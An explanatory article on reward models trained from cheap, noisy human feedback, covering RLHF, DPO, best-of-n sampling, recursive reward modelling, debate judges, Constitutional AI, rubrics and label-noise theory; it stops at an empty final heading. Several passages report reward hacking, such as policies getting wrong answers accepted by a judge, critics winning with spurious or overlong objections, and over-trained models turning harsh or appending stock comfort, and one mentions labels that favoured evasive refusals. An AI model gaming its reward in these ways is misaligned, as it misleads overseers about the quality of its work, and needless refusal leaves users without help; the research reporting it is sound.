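# Reward models learned from cheap, noisy human feedback, and their use in AI alignment

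## How a reward model is learned from human judgements

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an output of an AI system. Developers train it on human judgements until it gives higher scores to the outputs that people prefer. The reward model then takes the place of those people. Another network, the policy, produces thousands of outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn a network that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and other developers adopted the method. The judgements used to train a reward model are often few, hasty or wrong, and how much harm this does depends first on how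 the network turns them into scores.

For many goals, nobody can write down the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A programmer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple approximation could satisfy the formula while ruining the egg. Yet anyone can watch two attempts and say which went better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point about chatbots, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

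Reinforcement learning systems of the kind Christiano and colleagues worked with needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade all of it directly. A reward model learns from a person's judgements of a small sample and predicts how they would judge the rest.

### The 2017 experiments

In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) traces the practice of learning rewards from human feedback to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind later applied the idea to deep neural networks and much harder tasks.

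Their set-up ran three processes at the same time. In the first, an agent acted in a simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In the second, a rater compared pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and marked one as better, called a tie, or said that the two could not be compared. In the third, the reward model trained on all the answers so far, and the agent continued with the updated scores. To choose which pairs to show, the team trained several reward models and picked the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this did worse than picking at random.

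In the best-known result, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. They had no reward formula for this behaviour, but about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour, were enough to teach it. The result shows how little feedback the method needs from people who know exactly what they want, but it is weaker evidence about hired raters.

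The team tested the method on tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the agent. They compared human raters, mostly contractors, with a synthetic rater, a program that used the true reward to answer every comparison correctly. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded the steps that lead up to success.

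Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, but in Breakout and Space Invaders even 5,500 comparisons were not enough. Training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Q*bert, where short clips are hard to make sense of, the agent trained on human feedback failed to clear the first level. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so the 40% figure deserves little weight.

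In another test, the team collected all comparisons at the start of training. The agent later reached situations the reward model had never seen and began to behave strangely. In Pong, it sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's own outputs, called on-policy data.

### From comparisons to scores

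Raters give comparisons, while the training algorithm needs numbers. Christiano and colleagues had tried asking for absolute scores and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. To get from one to the other they used the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every output has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

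P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted share of judgements favouring one output over another is the logistic function of the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. The higher-scoring output is predicted to win 73% of judgements when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2, and the figure approaches 100% as the gap widens. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

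Training turns the formula round: the judgements are known and the scores have to be found. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network had given to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

Suppose the network scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the correction to the network is larger in the second case, by 73 to 27. Over many judgements of similar pairs, these corrections balance when the predicted share of raters choosing A equals the observed share. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap settles at about 1. Disagreement among raters therefore makes the gap smaller, but the network cannot distinguish disagreement caused by outputs of nearly equal quality from disagreement caused by careless raters.

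The plain formula implies that raters almost never err when the gap between two scores is very wide, but tired raters sometimes make mistakes even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This caps any predicted preference at 95% and limits how far one mistake on an easy pair can shift the scores.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to all of those scores leaves the predictions the same, so the data never fix the zero point, and a score of 3 on one prompt does not by itself mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

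### The pipeline for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues moved the method from video clips to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a language model to write in a cheerful or a descriptive style, using 5,000 comparisons in which a rater picked the best of four continuations. Raters preferred its text to the untuned model's in 86% to 88% of cases. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Later developers copied the version used for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI on top of the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

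Learning a reward model starts with a policy whose outputs are good enough to be worth judging. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came partly from the contractors themselves and partly from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The resulting network later served as the reference policy, against which OpenAI measured all further change.

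The team then drew four to nine answers to each prompt, mostly from the reference policy, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking saves reading time because the contractor reads the prompt only once, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, memorising its examples and predicting new ones worse. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step prevented this.

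To build the reward model, the team took a 6-billion-parameter copy of the imitation-trained network and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They trained this model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Because the network had already learned language, it only had to learn from the comparisons what people like.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Left to itself this process would carry the policy far from the text on which the reward model trained, and there the scores mean little. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Writing x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the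 quantity that training maximises is the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The average of the logarithm over answers the policy produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

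The smaller β is, the more the scores influence the policy. The policy that maximises the expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. A small β can therefore make the policy almost always choose the higher-scoring answer over the other, whether or not the raters had good grounds for the difference. Past some point, higher scores go with worse outputs, an effect known as overoptimisation.

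Raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Developers have since added many stages to InstructGPT's training recipe. In a 2026 talk, Lambert said that they have shifted effort towards tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and that AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. He said human preferences are still used but are no longer the industry's main focus.

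### Two ways to do without reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the policy untouched. Draw n answers to a prompt, score them all, keep the highest and discard the rest. This is best-of-n sampling. Its output has a distribution of its own, tilted towards high scores, and so it too has a KL divergence from the reference policy, for which researchers commonly use the expression

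log n − (n − 1)/n

The expression above follows from ranking every possible answer by score and letting u be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The average of the logarithm of that density is the expression above. For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the result is about 1.84 nats. Sixteen samples therefore produce a moderate shift, which grows slowly with more samples and reaches 5.9 nats at a thousand.

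In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the expression, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, always returning the better one gives the largest possible divergence, log 2 (0.69 nats), but the expression grows without limit as n increases. The error comes from duplicates among the samples. Duplicates are rare when answers are long and each is very improbable, so the expression is then nearly exact. For a question such as the capital of France, it is already loose at around 20 samples. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n samples beats a single sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. This win rate is based on the reward model's own scores, so human judges might not agree with it.

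Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the training and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer comes out as β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

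loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function. Training on comparisons with this loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the policy has the pair in the wrong order. No step draws fresh samples, and the KL constraint survives through the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, implicitly. The policy doubles as its own reward model, and since it is fitting the same comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, mistaken judgements enter it just as they enter a separate one. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert, who has built several models with it, puts it at roughly 80% or more of the final performance for far less work.

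### Cheap feedback and fidelity

"Cheap" feedback can mean that a developer needs few judgements, that each one takes seconds, or that the raters have no special skill. The contractors' feedback in 2017 was cheap in all three senses. They judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and were given only a sentence or two of description for the robotics tasks. But feedback can be cheap in one sense and not another. Experts trained the backflip with few judgements, each made quickly. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of freelancers' time, and spent much of their own time on instructions, feedback and a shared chat room.

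These savings cause different kinds of error. Too few judgements leave random error in the scores, which averages out with more data. Haste and lack of skill can make raters err consistently in the same direction, which more data does not correct. Ziegler and colleagues, who relied on a labelling company and about 100 example comparisons, found that the hired raters often disagreed with them. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

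Developers want fidelity, meaning that a reward model's rankings closely match the intended judgement on the outputs to which they apply it. They usually measure this by the model's accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had trained them 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Given that rate, even a model that always returned the majority's answer would match a single rater between 73% of the time, if the disagreement were concentrated in a few hard pairs, and 84% of the time, if it were spread evenly over all of them. The InstructGPT reward models may therefore have been close to the highest achievable accuracy or well short of it. Their accuracy also doesn't show whether the majority of raters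 was right.

How well a reward model matches human judgement also depends on the outputs it compares. In 97% of cases, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the original summary higher than a copy with the participants' roles reversed. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from its training, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost the rate at which raters agreed with one another. The team's reward models agreed with raters only 62% of the time when both summaries came from a policy already tuned on human feedback, which is the kind of pair a reward model has to rank if training is to continue.

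## The jobs a reward model does inside alignment methods

The same mistake by a reward model does more harm in some uses than in others. A model that usually ranks the better answer first may work well for picking one reply out of four, but ruin a policy trained for thousands of steps to maximize its scores. The difference depends mostly on how much more common each use can make the answers that the model wrongly scores high.

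### From filtering to full reinforcement learning

In filtering, the reward model scores a stock of finished answers, the developer keeps those above a cut-off, and the policy trains by imitating them. If the developer keeps a share s of the answers, each one kept becomes 1/s times as common as before, and the KL divergence from the original stock is log(1/s). That is 0.69 nats for the better half and 2.3 nats for the best tenth. An answer with a far too high score does no more harm than one scored just above the cut-off, because both are kept and neither gets extra weight. Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts, so a single cut-off for all prompts may discard good answers to one and keep poor answers to another. Ranking the answers within each prompt avoids this.

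Best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model ranks a few candidate answers, is usually done when the system is already in use. With four candidates, the divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.64 nats. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because it must be among the n draws before the reward model can choose it. At worst, the user gets an answer that the reference policy could have given.

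In rejection sampling, the developer draws n answers to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the policy to imitate the answers kept. If the imitation were perfect, a single answer from the policy after one round would match the best of n from the original policy. Further rounds compound the effect, so two rounds with n = 16 would give the best of 256. Suppose that one answer in a million contains a trick that gets the reward model's highest score. If the reward model were used only to pick the best of 16 answers for each user, about 16 users in a million would see the trick. Five perfect rounds of rejection sampling with the same reward model and n = 16 would put it into about 65% of all answers.

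Full reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Every score changes the policy a little, over hundreds or thousands of steps, and only the KL penalty limits how far it moves. The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose the one-in-a-million trick scores two points above every other answer. The optimal policy would use it about seven times in a million with β = 1, but 99.8% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training may never reach that optimum, since the policy has to produce the trick by chance before any reward can reinforce it.

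Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much a model can improve through full reinforcement learning with a rough grader. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, and the gain from training directly on its grades served as the maximum. When each small model trained on grades from a copy of itself, it achieved 8% of that gain on stories and 39% on research plans before the expert's grades began to fall. The researchers found that point by consulting the expert, so a developer without one would probably do worse.

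### Recursive reward modelling

All of these uses require someone who can tell a good output from a bad one. An unaided rater may not be able to do this for a folded protein, a corporate network or a 300-page report. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed giving raters assistants that are also trained with reward models. Developers first train an assistant, A1, with an ordinary reward model on a task that people can judge. People then use A1 to judge outputs on a harder task, and their judgements train a second reward model. Developers use that model to train A2, which helps people judge the next task. In one of the paper's examples, the final system runs experiments and writes a research paper, while another agent checks whether the system performed the experiments correctly and whether the text matches the results.

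The scheme assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and together the assistants have to cover everything that needs judging. If nobody checks the statistics, for example, the next agent can get them wrong in whatever way raises its score. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from level to level. If developers could bound the errors, the argument for trusting the whole chain would work like a proof by induction, in which each level's soundness follows from that of the level below.

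A developer might want a policy that summarises a 300-page report on a new drug in one page. Raters cannot read 300 pages for every comparison, so the developer first trains an assistant to summarise single chapters. Raters read a chapter and compare two summaries of it. According to chapter 7, the drug shortens the illness only in patients under 50. One summary includes the age limit in a clumsy sentence, and the other is crisp and leaves it out. A hurried rater picks the crisp one. A reward model trained on enough choices like this gives higher scores to crisp text without qualifications, and the assistant trained with that reward model learns to leave qualifications out.

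The developer next trains the policy that summarises the whole report. A rater compares two of its summaries, using the assistant's ten chapter summaries as a reference. Summary A reports that the drug shortens the illness. Summary B adds that it does so only in patients under 50. Nothing in the chapter summaries supports an age limit, so the rater marks B down for inventing one, and the second reward model learns to penalise a true statement. The rater judged correctly on the material available, but a bit of haste at the first level has caused a factual error at the second. Extra raters would not help, because they would read the same chapter summaries and agree, and their high agreement would hide the error.

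Small failure rates also add up over a report. If the assistant has a 90% chance of keeping the essential qualification in each chapter, and omissions are independent, only 35% of ten-chapter reports will contain all ten qualifications.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system much like this, built at OpenAI, that used novels instead of research reports. GPT-3 summarised passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Having raters read whole books would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive, so they compared each higher-level summary only with the summaries it was made from.

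The model was given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater at the next level up, working from that summary, could not have noticed the mistake. Ratings of the whole-book summaries were well below the ratings for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven.

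The team would have liked raters and reward models to check the original text when the summaries clashed, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that accept a million. A reward model could now read most books whole, although a human rater still can't do so for every comparison. In the drug example, a second assistant could search chapter 7 for the disputed age limit and show the rater the sentence. That would catch the error unless the second assistant had learned from raters with the same habit.

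### Debate with a learned judge

Debate also helps the judge, by having a second AI system argue against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

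Their example with prime numbers shows how a weak judge could settle a question it could not answer alone. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime, though real questions rarely divide this neatly.

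People do not have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed collecting human verdicts on some debates, training a reward model to predict them, and letting the model judge most of the rest. They argued that the reward model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers could test the model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

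Such a judge is under heavy pressure because both debaters train against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge was an ordinary language model following instructions. It had no answer key and had not been trained on human comparisons, as a reward model is. When the policy wrote solutions for the judge without a debate, it learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

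In the debate version, the same network also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that the solver lost. With the critic, the judge kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. But in early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but cut off some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues also point to a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

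A model may also react to a debate differently from the people it replaces. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. In one condition, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). The models were far more accurate than the people to begin with, so the gains are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who has tested a learned judge only on single answers knows little about how it will judge debates.

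### Constitutional AI and feedback from models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with an assistant that had been trained only to be helpful and would comply with harmful requests. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wi-fi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted it to criticise its own answer using a written principle and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They trained a fresh model on these revisions.

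The next stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), uses a reward model. The revised assistant wrote two answers to each of 182,831 mostly machine-written prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Another language model, the feedback model, received each pair as a multiple-choice question with one of 16 principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label. Anthropic combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

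The labels are probabilities, which the Bradley–Terry loss can use without modification. A label of 73% pulls the score gap towards 1, just as if 73 out of 100 raters had preferred that answer. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels came out close to 0% or 100%, and a 99% label pulls the gap towards 4.6. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap for any pair to about 0.4 or less.

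Written principles make a systematic error easier to fix. Anthropic's earlier human comparisons had favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and correcting this would have meant collecting new human comparisons. With a constitution, the developer can rewrite a principle and have the feedback model relabel the data. In the final tests, crowdworkers judged the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer non-evasive answers, while the older labels rewarded evasion.

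The disadvantage is that one feedback model supplies all the harmlessness labels, so if it misapplies a principle, it will probably do so in thousands of pairs. Using 16 principles guards against awkward wording in any one of them, but not against a systematic error in the feedback model. The reward model was also exploitable, as reward models usually are. Assistants trained against it for too long became overly harsh or ended their replies with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

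### Checkable rewards and rubrics

Some tasks need no model of human preferences, because a program can check whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs code against tests. Laboratories combined such checks with preference models early on. The reward for DeepMind's dialogue agent in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) was a preference score plus the average of the agent's scores for following a set of rules, minus penalties for length and bad formatting.

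By the end of 2024, developers usually divided scoring between rules and reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible, because they are harder for a policy to exploit, and a reward model for tasks without a definite answer, such as creative writing. Alibaba's Qwen team used three kinds of reward, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Rules checked formatting and instruction following. For questions with a reference answer, a language model compared the policy's answer with the reference. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the remaining open-ended queries, to make replies more helpful and engaging.

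Rubrics have since come into use for these remaining tasks. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about a child's fever, the criteria might be that the answer warns against aspirin (weight 5), names the temperature at which to see a doctor (3) and stays under 200 words (1). A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of those met. An answer that omits the aspirin warning but meets the other two criteria gets 4 points out of 9. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this method as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

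A program can sometimes check part of a rubric, even if it can't check all of it. For example, it can count the words in the fever answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei applied this idea to questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. For criteria with a definite answer, a language model only extracts the relevant part of the response, and a program checks it. A model judges the remaining criteria. Across 15 benchmarks, their policy scored an average of 4.7 points higher than the model they started from.

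A rubric is still a proxy, and anything it omits goes unscored. Leike and colleagues saw the same weakness in dividing up evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the model from before training.

Laboratories have also changed the preference model itself. NVIDIA uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training it by reinforcement learning on human preference data, and cites several earlier papers in which such models worked better on unfamiliar outputs than Bradley–Terry models. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used it to compare every pair of answers that the policy gave to a prompt, and adjusted the rewards for length, presumably because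 it expected a bias towards long answers. NVIDIA trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 kinds of task at once, including chat, safety, mathematics and code, after finding that training on one kind alone made the model much worse at others.

*DeepSeek-V4* drops the separate scalar reward model. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy scores its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its scoring. DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring robust with minimal human annotation, but gives no comparison with its old method. A model that grades its own work may also miss the mistakes it tends to make.

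These laboratories still use models of human preference mostly for helpfulness in conversation, style and creative writing, though laboratories that don't publish their methods may work differently. Creative writing may stop needing such models too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combined rubrics with a model's own pairwise choices and, without collecting new human labels, trained a model whose writing people preferred to the base model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The remaining tasks have no answer key, so developers need human judgments to check whether the reward model is right.

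### Pressure and fidelity by job

Entries marked "inference" follow from how the job works and have no direct experiment behind them.

| Job | Optimisation pressure | Fidelity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Low: 0.69 nats if the better half stays | Better than chance around the cut-off (inference) |
| Ranking a few candidates | Low: at most 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 | Roughly the right order among ordinary outputs of the reference policy (inference) |
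| Rejection sampling | Moderate, rising with each round: up to about 4.5 nats after two rounds of 16 | The right order among the outputs of each new policy (inference) |
| Full reinforcement learning | High: only the KL penalty limits it | Sound scores even on outputs unlike any that raters saw (inference); weak graders achieved 8% and 39% of the possible gain for Ye and Benton |
| Training assistants for recursive reward modelling | High, and repeated at every level (inference) | Very high for omissions, which later raters cannot see (inference); Wu and colleagues reported accumulating errors |
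| Judging debates | High: both debaters train against the judge | Enough to tell a sound objection from a spurious one (inference); less skill than the debaters, on the assumption of Irving and colleagues |
| Scoring harmlessness in Constitutional AI | High: full reinforcement learning, with stock phrases after over-training | A correct reading of the principles across all kinds of prompt (inference) |
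| Scoring answers against a rubric | High under full reinforcement learning | Accurate judgement of each criterion, and a list that leaves out nothing important (inference) |

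## Random errors in the labels, and how far more data cures them

A rater can know which of two answers is better and still click on the wrong one. Slips that are equally likely on every pair are random error. They make the scores less precise but leave the better answer ahead, so more comparisons can make up for them. The number of extra comparisons needed depends on how often raters slip and on which pairs.

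### Flipping labels at a fixed rate

Let p be the share of careful judgements that would favour answer A over answer B, and suppose that each label then flips with probability e. A label in favour of A can come from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and slips. Adding the two cases gives the share of labels that favour A:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

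Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below 0.5, q is on the same side of 0.5 as p, so with enough labels the better answer still gets the majority. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the worse answer gets the majority.

Random label errors do shrink the preferred response's lead, though. With e = 0.2, a true preference of 88% appears as 73% in the labels, and a reward model fitted to that pair learns a score gap of about 1 instead of 2. Even a unanimous preference appears as only 80%, a gap of 1.4. Wide gaps shrink proportionally more than narrow ones, so labels with random flips no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps act much like a larger β and keep the policy closer to the reference policy.

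The number of labels needed depends on the size of the lead. With n labels, the observed share varies by chance by about 1/(2√n). If flips multiply the lead by (1 − 2e), chance variation has to shrink by the same factor to keep the majority equally reliable, so n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times as many labels at e = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. The multiple is somewhat larger for lopsided pairs, because flips also make their labels more variable. If p is 73%, for example, the majority of about 10 clean labels is right 95% of the time. Matching that takes about 33 labels at e = 0.2 and about 310 at e = 0.4.

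Nobody collects 310 labels on one pair. A reward model pools what it learns from many similar pairs, but the same factor reappears. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bounded how far a policy trained by a noise-corrected version of DPO falls short of the best possible one. With d parameters in the policy and n comparisons, the shortfall is of order

1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n)

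so holding it constant again requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes a simplified, log-linear policy.

With a fixed amount of data, moderate noise does less damage than these multiples might suggest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for reward models trained with some random labels. With a quarter of the labels random, accuracy was 80.4% on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. That was close to the result without added noise. Accuracy was 75.7% with half the labels random and 53.2%, near chance, with all of them random. A random label is right half the time, so making half the labels random flips about 25% of them, a rate that requires four times the data according to the formula.

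How much noise a dataset tolerates also depends on how distinct its classes are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed a network after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than assuming that training runs until the loss stops falling. Their model represents prompts as points on a sphere, where prompts with opposite right answers form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new prompts stays near zero until e is close to one half, and e can get closer to one half as the dataset grows. For looser clusters, the data required grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Halving γ therefore quadruples the requirement, on top of the increase due to flipped labels.

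Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about personality traits, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The network stayed accurate at higher flip rates for a trait whose two classes lay 18.3 units apart in its representation than for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose classes lay 5.1 units apart. An instruction-tuned version of the same network separated both traits better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller network did worse on both measures. The theory covers single-token answers, but comparisons between long answers may not fall into two distinct clusters.

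### Errors on close pairs

Human raters make most of their errors when two answers are nearly equally good. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each and sorted the pairs by the gap between the two answers' reward model scores. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it did so on more than half, and 83% of its judgements matched the original human labels. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human raters, but people are plausibly inconsistent on the same kinds of pairs.

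A simple way to describe such errors is to divide every true score gap by a number τ greater than 1 before applying the logistic function. With τ = 2, raters choose the better of two answers six points apart 95% of the time, compared with 80% under uniform flipping at e = 0.2. Dividing by τ shrinks all gaps in the same proportion, so the labels still fit the Bradley–Terry model, and a developer who knew τ could undo its effect on the policy by dividing β by τ.

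The extra labels then go almost entirely to the close pairs, which need about τ² times as many, while the clear pairs need few. This is much better than uniform flipping, because confusing two nearly equal answers usually does little harm. The difficulty with close pairs matters more as training goes on, since a policy that has learned to avoid bad answers produces close pairs. Lin and colleagues calculated that estimating p to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required, and concluded that nobody could afford it.

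In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) compared kinds of error on simulated robots, where the true reward is known. They trained agents on noisy comparisons and measured their return as a percentage of the return from training on the true reward. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent reached 96% at the mildest setting and 79% at the strongest when errors were concentrated on close pairs, but 94% and 9% when they fell on the clearest pairs. The comparison is rough because the flip rates in the two series don't match, but it fits the arithmetic, in which a wrong label on an obvious pair has the largest effect on the scores.

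### What agreement between raters reveals

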